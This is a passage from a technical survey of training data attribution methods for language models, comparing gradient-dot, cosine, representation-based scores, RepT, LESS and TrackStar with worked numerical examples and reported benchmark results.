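A text has many tokens, and its gradient for a layer is the sum of their outer products. If the query's tokens have vectors $a_s, d_s$ and the training text's tokens have $a'_t, d'_t$, the dot product of the two gradients is

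$$\sum_{s}\sum_{t} (a_s \cdot a'_t)(d_s \cdot d'_t).$$

Grad-Dot sums these products over all the linear layers and adds the contributions of the remaining weights. For a query of 20 tokens and a training text of 500, each layer contributes 10,000 products, one for each pair of tokens, some positive and some negative. *Sven* (2026), which uses the same algebra to build an optimiser, notes that the gradient no longer factorises once we sum over positions. The score of a whole text is therefore not its overall activation similarity times its overall gradient similarity.

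Both similarities have to occur in the same pair of tokens. The query above has $a = (1, 0)$ and $d = (0, 2)$. Suppose the first token of a two-token training text has the query's activation but an output gradient of $(1, 0)$, and the second has the query's output gradient but an activation of $(0, 1)$. The products of the similarities are $1 \times 0$ and $0 \times 4$, so the text scores 0 even though it contains both of the query's vectors.

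The formula also saves computation. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, use it to score examples during training. Their method uses a rule from game theory to divide the fall in a query's loss among the training examples, and its simplest version gives the same scores as step-by-step TracIn. One backward pass over a batch yields $a$ and $d$ for every token of every text, so the dot products require no separate gradient for each example. The researchers call this a "ghost dot-product". When they trained a small GPT-2 model, it added almost nothing to the running time and was more than 30 times as fast as computing each gradient separately.

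The saving depends on the length of the texts. For texts of $T$ tokens, the method stores two $T \times T$ tables of numbers per layer instead of a gradient. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, one gradient has 16.8 million entries. Together, the two tables are smaller than the gradient for texts of up to about 2,900 tokens. For longer texts, Wang and colleagues recommend forming the gradients. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026), which studies how to weight data in fine-tuning, notes that the work grows with the square of the text length and in proportion to the number of queries.

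Corrections to the gradient can stop it from being an outer product. Adam's correction generally does, because it divides each entry $d_i a_j$ by a different number. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* therefore replaces the scaling with a linear approximation that can use the ghost technique again. This method processed 88 examples a second, compared with 26 for computing each corrected gradient in full.

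The curvature correction in influence functions fares better. Let $A$ and $S$ be the two matrices that EK-FAC estimates for a layer, from its input activations and its output gradients. If we used only these, the score for a pair of tokens would be

$$(a^{\top} A^{-1} a')\,(d^{\top} S^{-1} d').$$

Each factor is still a similarity, but directions common to most texts now count for less. EK-FAC's later stages break the exact factorisation.

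### RepSim

RepSim (representation similarity) drops the output gradients and ranks training examples by their activations alone. It needs only a forward pass, since it has no loss to differentiate. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses the vector at the last token in the final layer, on the grounds that it gathers the information the model needs to predict the next word. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) uses the same vector and also tests an average over all tokens. Other methods replace the single activation with a difference between two activations.

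In the worked example, RepSim gives examples one and two the same score, a cosine of 0.71. Its score does not include the factor that distinguishes texts that would change the query's output from texts that would not.

What RepSim can detect depends on which token supplies the activation vector. At the last token of the question, the activation does not yet depend on the answer. Two training pairs that ask for the symbol of element 47 in the same words therefore have identical activations there, even if one answers "Na" and the other "Ag". At the last token of the whole text, the activation can reflect the answer too, but it does not show how well the model predicted that answer. RepSim therefore cannot distinguish an example that would change the model a great deal in training from one that would not change it at all. A negative score also does not identify an opponent, because opposition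 depends on the output gradients as well.

RepSim does not use the loss, which is an advantage for examples that the model has finished learning. In the earlier two-weight model, Grad-Dot gave the fully learned training example a score of zero. Its input $(1, 1)$ still has a cosine of 0.71 with the query's input $(1, 0)$, so RepSim still ranks it as relevant. In their 2024 paper, Li and colleagues recorded scores during fine-tuning. RepSim kept identifying the expected examples as the models converged, while the gradient-based scores were poor and unstable.

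Representer points, an older score, lies between RepSim and Grad-Dot. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) describes it as the similarity of the final activations multiplied by the training example's loss gradient for the output under investigation. It does not use the query's own gradient. For the second output in the worked example, this score does separate the two training examples, because example one has a gradient of 1 there and example two has a gradient of 0.

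Activation scores and gradient scores also produce different rankings in practice. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 attribution methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately in their rankings of the training data. Methods that used different kinds agreed little, and their agreement varied from task to task. RepSim is therefore a doubtful substitute for a full gradient ranking, even where both methods do well on the same benchmark.

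### Why leave weight space?

Li and colleagues introduced Representation Gradient Tracing (RepT) in the paper that describes the silver experiment. RepT uses activations and activation gradients but no weight gradients. They give three reasons for abandoning weight gradients: the gradients are too large to compute and store for every example, spreading the signal over billions of weights makes it noisy, and a change in one weight has no interpretable connection to behaviour or knowledge. Research on controlling models by editing their activations directly also encouraged them.

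The argument from size is strongest when training changes all the weights. For a model with seven billion weights, a full gradient took 25.1 gigabytes per example, while RepT's vector took 14 kilobytes. LESS compresses each gradient to 32 kilobytes but must still compute it first. After full fine-tuning, LESS took 140 hours and RepT took 0.43. With LoRA, which trains far fewer weights, LESS took 0.56 hours and RepT 0.37, and LESS was slightly faster for a model ten times as large.

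For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the gradient has 16.8 million entries, but at any one token it depends on only 8,192 numbers, the entries of $a$ and $d$. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how widely the information is spread. Noise is more likely to come from the sum over layers and token pairs, most of which have little to do with the behaviour in question.

As evidence of the gap between weights and behaviour, Li and colleagues cite an experiment from their 2024 paper, in which they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on harmless data, harmful data or a mixture and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. Harmless data changed the compliance rate by 0.24 percentage points and harmful data by 90.71, yet both moved the weights 0.13 from their starting point. The models trained on harmful and on mixed data were 0.16 apart in weight space, but their compliance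 rates differed by only 0.47 percentage points.

These figures show that the size of a weight change is a bad measure of its effect on behaviour, but Grad-Dot and influence functions also use its direction. The planted and correct silver pairs above could move the weights equally far and still have opposite effects on the query. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that comparing gradient directions must fail.

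### How RepT works

RepT first selects one layer, by a rule based on how much the activations change between neighbouring layers. It then builds a vector, which Li and colleagues call a signature, for the query and for each training example. The first half of the signature is the activation at the last token of the prompt, $H_{\text{last}}$. The second half is the activation gradient at the first token of the response, $g_{\text{first}}$. RepT joins them end to end and takes the cosine similarity:

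$$h(z) = [\,H_{\text{last}}(z)\,;\; g_{\text{first}}(z)\,], \qquad \text{score}(z, q) = \cos\big(h(z), h(q)\big).$$

For a model whose activations have 4,096 entries, the signature has 8,192. The researchers reason that the last prompt token summarizes the request most fully, because the model is about to answer. They interpret the gradient at the first response token as showing how the model's representation would have to change for the model to begin the target response. They offer these as intuitions and do not derive the score from the effect of a training step.

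Only the gradient half can distinguish two examples with the same prompt and different responses. The activation half does not depend on the response, and neither does RepSim's vector when it comes from the end of the question.

The layer determines how much of the response the gradient half reflects. A language model predicts each token from the final-layer vector at the previous position, so the final-layer vector at the first response token affects only the prediction of the second. In lower layers, the vector at the first token can also affect later predictions through attention, which combines information from different tokens, so its gradient includes effects on the rest of the response. In the answer "The element found at position 47 on the periodic table is Na", the first token is "The" and the error is the last word, "Na". If RepT uses the final layer, the gradient at "The" is the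 same whether the answer ends in "Na" or the correct "Ag", apart from any difference in the number of tokens.

RepT also has a score for individual tokens, which an investigator can apply once the first score has found a suspicious example. It divides the activation gradient at every response token by its length. It then adds up the query's normalised gradients, $\hat g(q)_s$, and takes the dot product of the total with each of the training example's:

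$$\text{score}_t(z, q) = \Big(\sum_s \hat g(q)_s\Big) \cdot \hat g(z)_t.$$

A training token's score is the sum of its cosines with all the tokens in the query's response. Suppose the response has two tokens, with gradients $(0, 2)$ and $(3, 4)$. These normalise to $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, which sum to $(0.6, 1.8)$. A training token with gradient $(0, 5)$ scores 1.8, and so does one with gradient $(0, 0.01)$, although the model has almost nothing left to learn from the second.

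This score uses gradients but not activations, the reverse of RepSim. For the query about element 47, it highlighted "Na" in the planted answer about the Roman denarius. Li and colleagues call that token the direct cause of the error, but they did not change it and retrain the model, so the score shows only that the gradients point in similar directions.

They also list as an advantage that RepT needs only one backward pass per example, whereas they say gradient-based methods must compute a gradient for each token in turn. The outer-product formula avoids this repetition, because one backward pass supplies $a$ and $d$ at every token. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the formula to divide gradient-based scores among the tokens of a training document. Following Grosse and colleagues, they add that a token's share does not measure the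 effect of deleting that token, because the activations at one token also carry information from earlier ones.

### Multiplying and joining

Grad-Dot multiplies the similarity of the activations by the similarity of the gradients. Joining the vectors adds them instead, since the dot product of two joined vectors is $a \cdot a' + d \cdot d'$. The cosine of the joined vectors is then a weighted sum of the two separate cosines:

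$$\frac{|a||a'|\cos(a, a') + |d||d'|\cos(d, d')}{\sqrt{|a|^2 + |d|^2}\,\sqrt{|a'|^2 + |d'|^2}}.$$

The vectors' lengths set the weights. For the query $a = (1, 0)$ and $d = (0, 2)$, the methods give the following scores. The last column gives the joined cosine after dividing every gradient, including the query's, by 100.

| Training example | $a'$ | $d'$ | Grad-Dot | RepSim (cosine) | Joined cosine | Joined cosine, gradients ÷ 100 |
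|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example one: similar activation, same gradient direction | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Example two: similar activation, unrelated gradient | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Unrelated activation, same gradient | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Same activation, opposite gradient | (1, 0) | (0, −2) | −4 | 1 | −0.60 | 1.00 |
| Opposite activation, opposite gradient | (−1, 0) | (0, −2) | 4 | −1 | −1 | −1.00 |

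Multiplying the activation and gradient similarities gives zero if either is zero, while joining the vectors can give a high score when only one similarity is high. The example with an unrelated activation has the highest joined score in the table, 0.80, although a training step on it would leave this layer's output for the query unchanged. The example with both vectors reversed has exactly the same weight gradient as the query, because the two minus signs cancel in the product, but joining ranks it last.

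Joining is also sensitive to the relative size of the gradient and activation halves. Dividing all the gradients by 100 divides every Grad-Dot score by 10,000 and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the same division turns the joined scores into activation similarities, and examples one and two become indistinguishable at two decimal places. The example with the opposite gradient, an opponent, rises to the top with a score of 1.00.

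Gradients can easily shrink this much. Yu and colleagues point out that the gradient of the usual loss on a token contains the factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. Once the model has learned to give a token a probability of 0.99, this factor is 0.01. Averaging the loss over a response of 100 tokens divides each token's contribution by another 100.

Whether RepT suffers from this depends on the lengths of its two halves. Li and colleagues don't describe rescaling the vectors before joining them, but they did test each half separately. The joined vector identified harmful training examples better than either the activation or the gradient alone on all three of their models. Removing the gradient half made the results worse, so its contribution was not negligible in this task.

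Another of their measurements suggests that the activation half of the signature is nevertheless the longer one. They found that as responses get longer, the signature's length stays stable, while the weight gradient's length falls because it averages over more tokens. The same averaging should shrink RepT's gradient half, so if that half made up much of the signature, the signature's length would probably fall too.

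Both findings can be true, because a small gradient half can still decide between examples whose activations are almost equally similar to the query's. In the last column of the table, example one scores 0.7071 and example two scores 0.7069. But if example two's activation were $(1, 0.99)$ instead of $(1, 1)$, it would score 0.7105 and rank first. The ablation therefore supports joining for those models and that task, but the balance between the halves could differ elsewhere. Dividing each half by its own length before joining would weight them equally. The score would then be the average of the two cosines, which is 0.85 for example one and 0.35 for example two. However, this would also give full weight to gradients close to zero, whose direction may be determined by noise.

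## What does normalising the score change?

The dot product of two gradients equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so an example with a very long gradient can score high for queries that have little to do with it. Suppose the query's gradient has length 1. A relevant training example's gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the query's, while an unrelated example's gradient has length 100 and a cosine of 0.05. Grad-Dot scores the relevant example 0.9 and the unrelated one 5. The unrelated example will also rank near the top for any other query whose gradient has a slightly positive cosine with its own.

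Most examples with long gradients are ones that the model predicts badly, such as outliers and mislabelled data. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, measured how far such examples crowd out others in rankings by influence functions. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and listed the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images. The 50,000 entries in these lists included only 4,869 different images. The classifier gave the labels of these images an average probability of just 0.511.

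### Relative influence and the gradient cosine

Barshan and colleagues' remedy, RelatIF (relative influence), limits how much an example may change the model as a whole. It ranks examples by how much each could change the query's loss if reweighting it could move the model's weights by no more than a small distance $\delta$. Write $g_q$ and $g_z$ for the gradients of the query and the training example. According to the influence function, giving $z$ an extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the model's weights by $-\epsilon H^{-1} g_z$. To move them exactly $\delta$, we must set $\epsilon$ to $\delta / |H^{-1} g_z|$. The resulting change in the query's loss is proportional to

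$$\frac{g_q^{\top} H^{-1} g_z}{|H^{-1} g_z|}.$$

A second version limits the expected squared change in the model's loss instead of the distance. It divides the influence by $\sqrt{g_z^{\top} H^{-1} g_z}$, the square root of the example's influence on itself, with a related matrix (the Fisher information) in place of $H$. With RelatIF, the lists for the same 10,000 test images contained 26,430 different training images, and their labels had an average probability of 0.928.

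If we replace the curvature with the identity matrix, both versions become $g_q \cdot g_z / |g_z|$. Dividing by the length of the query's gradient as well leaves the ranking for that query unchanged and gives Grad-Cos:

$$\text{Grad-Cos}(z, q) = \frac{\nabla L(q, \theta_T) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta_T)}{|\nabla L(q, \theta_T)|\,|\nabla L(z, \theta_T)|}.$$

In the example above, the relevant and unrelated examples now score 0.9 and 0.05. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) derives Grad-Cos from influence functions this way. The gradient cosine is older than RelatIF. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a 2010 paper on image retrieval.

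### What the cosine discards

Under plain gradient descent, an example with a longer gradient moves the weights further, which is part of its real effect. Grad-Dot includes this effect because it assumes the same learning rate $\eta$ for every example, as Li and colleagues point out in their paper on counterfactuals. The cosine describes a step where each example has its own learning rate, $\eta / |g_z|$, so all examples move the weights equally far. It therefore estimates how well the direction of an example's update suits the query, but not how much the example contributed.

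Barshan and colleagues also measured how much less influential the top-ranked examples are after normalisation. For each of 100 test images of handwritten digits, they removed each method's top-ranked training image in turn and retrained the classifier with the same random seed. Removing the influence function's top-ranked image changed the weights and the training losses about ten times as much as removing RelatIF's did. The outliers at the top of the original lists did have large effects on the model. Barshan and colleagues accept that such examples may be useful for debugging a model, but think they explain a single prediction poorly.

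Debugging often relies on self-influence, the score an example receives when it is also the query. Under Grad-Dot, this is the squared length of the example's gradient. A mislabelled image conflicts with the correctly labelled images around it, so the model tends to fit it badly and its gradient stays long. Garima and colleagues ranked the training set by self-influence to look for mislabelled images. Under cosine similarity, every example with a nonzero gradient has a self-influence of exactly 1, so the score can't rank them. Dividing only by the training gradient's length, as RelatIF does when the curvature is the identity, gives a self-influence of $|g_z|$, which can still flag bad labels.

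The cosine also gives lower scores to documents that cover several subjects. Suppose one sentence of a document has the same gradient as the query, with length 1, and the rest of the document adds a gradient of length 3 at right angles to it. The dot product with the query is 1 with or without the rest. The cosine falls from 1 to 0.32, although a training step on the whole document would, to first order, reduce the query's loss as much as a step on that sentence alone.

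On the other hand, normalising can restore the scores of examples that the model has almost finished learning. In the earlier two-weight model, when the weights reach (0.49, 0.49) near the end of training, the training example's gradient is (−0.02, −0.02) and the query's is (−0.51, 0). Grad-Dot has fallen from 1 at the start of training to 0.01, but the cosine is still 0.71. At (0.5, 0.5), the training example's gradient is zero, so the cosine is undefined.

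An investigator can check how much a score depends on gradient length by comparing it with a ranking that uses length alone and no query. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), which attributes behaviour learned in reinforcement learning to the attempts a model trained on, includes such a ranking. If this ranking finds the responsible attempts about as well as the scores that use a query, the apparent precision of those scores comes from gradient length and is little evidence about gradient direction.

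### Whole gradients, layers, tokens and weights

Grad-Cos divides the whole gradient by one number, so layers with long gradients still dominate the result. Suppose the query and a training example have the gradients (10, 0) and (0, 10) in one layer, and both have (1, 0) in another. The cosine of the whole gradients is 0.01, but the layers' separate cosines are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. *Grad Detect* (2026), a method for detecting false statements in generated text, computes a separate cosine for each layer, on the grounds that gradient length varies with the text's length and vocabulary.

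RepT's token score normalises at every token, but it uses activation gradients. Normalising weight gradients at every token would remove the factor $1 - p$, which shrinks the gradients of tokens that the model already predicts well. An experiment by Chang and colleagues with TRAK suggests how much this factor matters. TRAK takes gradients of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ instead of the loss. At each token, this gradient is the loss gradient with the opposite sign and without the factor $1 - p$. TRAK puts the factor back as an average over the whole text.

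The test used mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first supporting sentence in the ranking, averaged over all queries. Chang and colleagues got 0.122 when they applied the factor at each token, but only 0.001 when they applied the average to the whole text. Dividing each token's gradient by its length would cancel the same factor and probably hurt the ranking similarly, because predictable words would count as much as informative ones.

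The optimiser correction described earlier divides each entry of an example's gradient by a number that depends on the weight but not on the example. If we treat these numbers as fixed, doubling an example's gradient still doubles its score, so methods can apply the correction first and then normalise the whole gradient.

Schoenegger and Roth compared raw, unit-length and Adam-adjusted gradients in their fine-tuned models. The similarities between training documents were much the same in all three versions, but the rankings of all the documents for a query agreed less closely. They did not test which ranking was most accurate.

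### LESS and the length of answers

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, combine the optimiser correction with the cosine. They use a few examples of a skill as queries and select the fine-tuning data that should improve it. The score is

$$\text{LESS}(z, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar\eta_i \, \cos\big(\nabla L(q, \theta_i),\, \Gamma(z, \theta_i)\big).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the checkpoint after the $i$th pass over the data, $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate during that pass, and $\Gamma(z, \theta_i)$ is the negative of the direction in which Adam would adjust the weights for $z$. The correction applies only to the training example because training takes a step on $z$ but not on the query, which contributes only the gradient of its loss.

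Adam's running averages depend on earlier training. To get these averages and the checkpoints, Xia and colleagues first train the model with LoRA for four passes over a random 5 per cent of the data. They then compress each vector to 8,192 numbers.

Xia and colleagues use the cosine because they found that longer answers had shorter gradients, which made the plain dot product favour short answers. Averaging the loss over a longer answer tends to shorten its gradient because the gradients of the tokens partly cancel. If 100 tokens had gradients of length 1 at right angles to one another, the average would have a length of only 0.1.

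They measured the effect by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 5 per cent of about 270,000 examples, selected by the dot product, by the cosine or at random. The examples selected by the dot product were only a tenth to a fifth as long as the random ones. The model's average score over three benchmarks was 45.7 with the dot product, 46.0 with random selection and 49.3 with the cosine. For a multiple-choice benchmark, the cosine also selected short examples, about a seventh as long as the random ones, which may be because the answers to such questions are short.

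Xia and colleagues do not attribute this bias to the influence formula. They think selecting individual tokens would be a better solution, since only some tokens in an answer help, but they decided it would take too much computation. Later work still uses the cosine for similar reasons. *Influcoder* (2026), which trains a smaller model to imitate influence rankings, uses the cosine of LoRA gradients as its reference score so that examples with large gradient norms don't get too much weight.

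### TrackStar

Chang and colleagues designed TrackStar for pretraining, where texts vary greatly in length. They sum the gradients of a text's tokens instead of averaging them, which reverses the bias that Xia and colleagues found. In the example with 100 tokens, the sum has a length of 10. The sum and the average point in the same direction, so they give the same cosine.

They applied the method to a model with eight billion parameters, which they had trained on two passes over English C4, a collection of web text with 160 billion tokens. TrackStar works in six steps:

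1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each passage, summed over its tokens. For a query, the sum covers only the tokens of the completion. The gradient includes all the weights except the token embeddings.
2. Divide each entry by $\sqrt{V}$, where $V$ is an estimate of that entry's average squared value. Adafactor, an optimiser related to Adam, computes these estimates during training. This prevents a few weights with unusually large gradients from dominating the score.
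3. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers with a random projection, $P$, which approximately preserves dot products. The method divides the weights into 16 groups and compresses each to 4,096 numbers.
4. Multiply by $R^{-1/2}$, where $R$ is an approximation of the curvature calculated from the compressed gradients.
5. Divide the vector by its length.
6. Take the dot product of the query's vector with the stored vector of every passage.

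In symbols, the first four steps and the final score are

$$G(z) = R^{-1/2} P\, \frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad \text{TrackStar}(z, q) = \frac{G(z)}{|G(z)|} \cdot \frac{G(q)}{|G(q)|}.$$

The query's vector goes through the same steps as the passage's, so the optimiser correction enters the score twice and each product of gradient entries is divided by $V$. One Adam step on the passage would divide it by only $\sqrt{V}$, as in LESS. Chang and colleagues instead justify the correction as a simple approximation of the inverse curvature. Step 4 also multiplies each vector by $R^{-1/2}$, so their dot product contains $R^{-1}$, as in an influence function. Dividing the dot product by the vectors' lengths then gives the second version of RelatIF, with $R$ as the curvature.

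Unit length alone did not stop some passages from ranking high for many queries. Chang and colleagues' queries used templates such as "is located in the following country", and passages that resembled the template came up whatever the fact. They therefore calculate $R$ from the gradients of the queries as well as those of the training data:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{eval}} + (1 - \lambda) R_{\text{train}}.$$

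The directions that most queries share then count for less. For C4, setting $\lambda$ to 0.99 reduced the weight of roughly 1,000 of the 65,536 directions.

The table gives the results of adding the corrections one by one, with the labelled Wikipedia sentences as the candidates.

| Version of the score | Mean reciprocal rank | Recall at 10 | Tail-patch score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
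| Plain dot product | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| Unit length | 0.266 | 0.358 | 0.65 |
| Unit length and curvature | 0.290 | 0.399 | 0.85 |
| Unit length and optimiser correction | 0.300 | 0.413 | 0.71 |
| Unit length, optimiser correction and curvature | 0.295 | 0.406 | 0.87 |
| TrackStar (the same, with the mixed curvature) | 0.365 | 0.496 | 0.90 |

Normalising made the largest difference, multiplying the mean reciprocal rank by four and nearly doubling the tail-patch score. Using the optimiser correction and the ordinary curvature correction together added little over using one, because both reduce the weight of directions in which gradients are usually large. The mixed curvature then improved the mean reciprocal rank by about a quarter. The random projection makes the method practical to run but does not improve accuracy. For the largest model, results were still improving as the vectors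 grew to 65,536 numbers, but storing vectors of that size for C4 already took 87 terabytes.

Unit length mattered even more on C4, where passages can have up to 2,048 tokens. With the optimiser correction but neither unit length nor curvature, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.003 and the tail-patch score was 0.04 percentage points. The dot product often retrieved long, irrelevant passages. Adding unit length raised the figures to 0.252 and 1.95, and the full method reached 0.338 and 2.11. (BM25, which ignores the model, still found supporting passages more often.)

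The improvement in tail-patch scores is surprising, because a longer gradient should produce a larger training step. Chang and colleagues conclude that normalising removes noise, namely passages with long gradients that ranked high without raising the probability of the target text. Another possible reason is that Adafactor, in its standard form, limits the overall size of each update, so a long gradient need not produce a proportionally large step.

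Repetitive passages remain a problem after normalising. When the query is the model's false claim that *Présent* is an English word, one of the top passages repeats the sentence "Sorry, this entry is only available in English" many times. Normalising cancels the extra length that repetition adds to the summed gradient. But the passage contains little else, so its gradient points mostly in the direction of the repeated sentence, and its cosine with the query can be higher than that of a varied passage that contains the relevant statement once.

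### How well does the cosine perform in tests?

In an early systematic comparison, Hanawa and colleagues tested Grad-Cos and 13 other similarity measures on small classifiers of images, short texts and tables, but not on generative language models. They first compared each measure's rankings under a trained model with its rankings under a model with random weights. If the two rankings agree closely, the measure depends little on what the model has learned. In the second test, they checked whether the top-ranked training example belonged to the class that the model predicted for the test example. For the third, they merged the original classes at random into two, trained a model to tell these two apart, and checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same original class as the test example.

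Grad-Cos passed the first test. On average, it succeeded for 99.6 per cent of test examples in the second and 75.3 per cent in the third, the best results of any measure. The averages were 70.1 and 40.3 per cent for Grad-Dot, and 37.2 and 30.9 per cent for influence functions. When Hanawa and colleagues examined the failures, they found that a few training images with extremely long gradients ranked first for many test images, whatever their class.

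The second and third tests measure resemblance, so they favour a score that ranks examples with the same label highly. In a linear classifier, one factor of the gradient cosine is the cosine of the two prediction errors. Hanawa and colleagues show that this factor is never negative for examples with the same label but can be negative for those with different labels. The tests count retrieving an example from another class as a failure, even though that example may have a large effect on the model. Hanawa and colleagues recommended Grad-Cos for showing users similar examples, a narrower purpose than predicting the effects of training.

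Newer tests that do involve training, the tail-patch scores from TrackStar and the benchmark results from LESS, also favour the cosine, in much larger models. The evidence is more mixed in *CompassPlay* (2026), which rewards one model for setting problems that help to train another. On problems unlike those in training, the dot product led for much of the run, but over the last quarter the cosine was ahead by 3.0 percentage points on these problems and by 2.3 on problems like those in training. These results come from a single pair of runs, and the dot product wins outright in some other comparisons.

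The studies agree less about curvature. In Hanawa and colleagues' tests, RelatIF did better than ordinary influence functions but worse than Grad-Cos, which omits the curvature. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* also reports more coherent examples without it. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, curvature improved a score already normalised to unit length. The results may differ because some studies approximated the curvature better than others, or because the first two judged resemblance while Chang and colleagues used the tail-patch score, which measures an effect.

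Hanawa and colleagues' explanation, that gradient length causes the same examples to score highly for many outputs, does not hold for every model. In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four music-generating models on 30,000 ten-second segments and scored every segment against 480 generated pieces. They put the scores for each piece on the same scale, then calculated the share of the total variance that came from differences between the segments' average scores across all the pieces. This share would be about 0.2 per cent if no segment tended to score higher than the others. Across the four models, it was 10.6 to 40.3 per cent for Grad-Dot and 10.6 to 40.1 per cent for Grad-Cos.

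Gradient length was almost uncorrelated with these averages, so it could not explain them. The gradients of the generated pieces instead shared a common direction, and segments whose gradients pointed that way scored high for most of the pieces. Normalising a vector leaves its direction unchanged, so it cannot remove this advantage. All the segments had the same duration, which may have made their gradient lengths more alike than those of web pages or chat answers. Methods that weight the dot product by an estimate of curvature reduced the shared part to between 1 and 13 per cent. TrackStar's mixed curvature similarly reduced the number of passages that merely matched a template.

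## Which layers, tokens and loss should be compared?

A training step changes every trained weight, so the first-order estimate of its effect on the query adds up contributions from every layer. Researchers often keep only some of these contributions, to save computation or leave out noise. They can also choose which tokens of a training document to count and which loss to differentiate at each one. On some tasks, changing only the loss can raise the share of the right documents retrieved from almost none to almost all.

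### The last layer and the cancellation effect

The last layer takes the least compute to use, because its gradient at a token is the outer product of the final activation and the model's prediction errors, and a forward pass computes both. Li, Le and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* that many studies of classifiers use only the final layer for this reason.

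In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh and colleagues object to using only the last layer. They argue that the activations entering it carry "shared logic", meaning features that many examples share. Different examples then produce large, opposing updates to the same weights, most of which cancel.

Suppose a classifier of film reviews has a final activation that is high for any strongly worded review. Favourable reviews raise the weight that links this activation to the label "positive", and unfavourable ones lower it. If 100 favourable reviews each raise the weight by 1 and 95 unfavourable ones each lower it by 1, the weight rises by only 5, although the sizes of the individual changes add up to 195. For a strongly worded favourable query, this weight gives every favourable review the same high score and every unfavourable one the same low score, whatever the reviews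 are about.

Deleting ten of the favourable reviews may also change little. The weight starts to settle lower, but the classifier then fits the unfavourable reviews better, so their gradients shrink until they balance those of the remaining favourable reviews, close to the weight's old value. Influence functions scale down gradients in such directions, but TracIn counts an example's effect in full even when other examples undo it.

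Yeh and colleagues' alternative, TracIn-WE, applies TracIn to the word embeddings at the other end of the model. An embedding table holds one vector $e_w$ for each word $w$. A text's gradient for that vector is zero unless the text contains the word, so at each checkpoint the dot product reduces to a sum over the words that the query and the training example share:

$$\sum_{w \in q \cap z} \nabla_{e_w} L(q) \cdot \nabla_{e_w} L(z).$$

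Only texts that contain a word update its vector, so fewer opposing updates cancel each other out. The score is also a sum over individual words, which shows how much each one contributes.

Gradients at the embedding layer can capture more than superficial overlap. Although a word has the same embedding in every sentence, its gradient depends on context because backpropagation passes through all the higher layers. If one review calls a performance "cold" and another calls the weather "cold", the gradients for the word can point in different directions. On three text-classification tasks, deleting the examples that TracIn-WE ranked highest changed the models' predictions much more than deleting those chosen by last-layer methods.

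Generated text raises two difficulties that classification does not. First, if a response ends in "Na" with no end marker after it, the model predicts that token but doesn't use it as input for another prediction, so the input embedding of "Na" gets no gradient from it. Second, many language models use one table for both input embeddings and output scores, so every token in the vocabulary gets a gradient from every text. This brings the last layer's gradient back into the similarity score.

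### RepT's layer rule

RepT compares activations and activation gradients at a single layer. Li and colleagues choose that layer by running a small set of task-specific texts through the model and measuring how similar each layer's activations are to those of the layer before. The similarity usually follows a U-shaped curve across the layers or drops sharply at the end, and they use the layer where it is lowest. If the similarities for four successive layers were 0.95, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.93, they would use the second. If the curve has no single lowest point, they use the last layer.

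The reasoning is that activations are most specific to the task where they change most, before the model settles on a prediction. But a large change can have other causes, and the rule doesn't include a test of whether the chosen layer gives accurate attributions. Li and colleagues tested this separately by running RepT at different layers. When they traced harmful answers, nearly every layer worked, though the early ones were slightly less precise. When they traced factual errors, layers with low similarity to their neighbours did better, which is consistent with the rule. The last layer usually did well on both tasks.

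This success does not contradict the cancellation argument, which is about last-layer weights and the effects of deleting examples. RepT uses no weight gradients, and its layer test measured how many planted examples the method found. Li and colleagues leave a systematic study of which depth suits which task to future work.

### Learned weights for every layer

The dot product of two gradients is a sum of one dot product per layer, or per any other group of weights. Writing $a_j$ for the contribution of group $j$, we can give each group its own weight:

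$$\text{score}(z, q) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j\, a_j(z, q).$$

Setting every $w_j$ to 1 gives Grad-Dot, and setting all but one to zero gives a single-layer score. Li, Le and colleagues (a different group from the one behind RepT) learn the weights from data.

They model each group's contribution as a noisy measurement of the true influence $I$, so that $a_j = \alpha_j I + \epsilon_j$, where the noise $\epsilon_j$ has variance $\sigma_j^2$ and is independent across groups. The signal-to-noise ratio is then highest when each group's weight $w_j$ is proportional to $\alpha_j / \sigma_j^2$. For example, suppose two layers are equally sensitive to the true influence but have noise variances of 1 and 4. Up to a common factor, the ratio is 0.8 with equal weights, 1 with only the cleaner layer, and 1.25 when the noisier layer has a quarter of the other's weight. Dropping a noisy layer can therefore be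 better than weighting it equally, but reducing its weight is better still. The assumption of independent noise is doubtful for neighbouring layers, since backpropagation passes the same error signal through both.

The true influences are unknown, so the method starts from an existing ranking. It takes the $k$ highest-scoring examples for each query and adjusts the weights to make their average score as large as possible relative to the overall size of all the scores. It then ranks the examples again and repeats. This can amplify a signal already present, but if the original score favours the wrong examples, the method will learn to favour them more strongly. Li, Le and colleagues acknowledge that the weights inherit some of the original method's biases.

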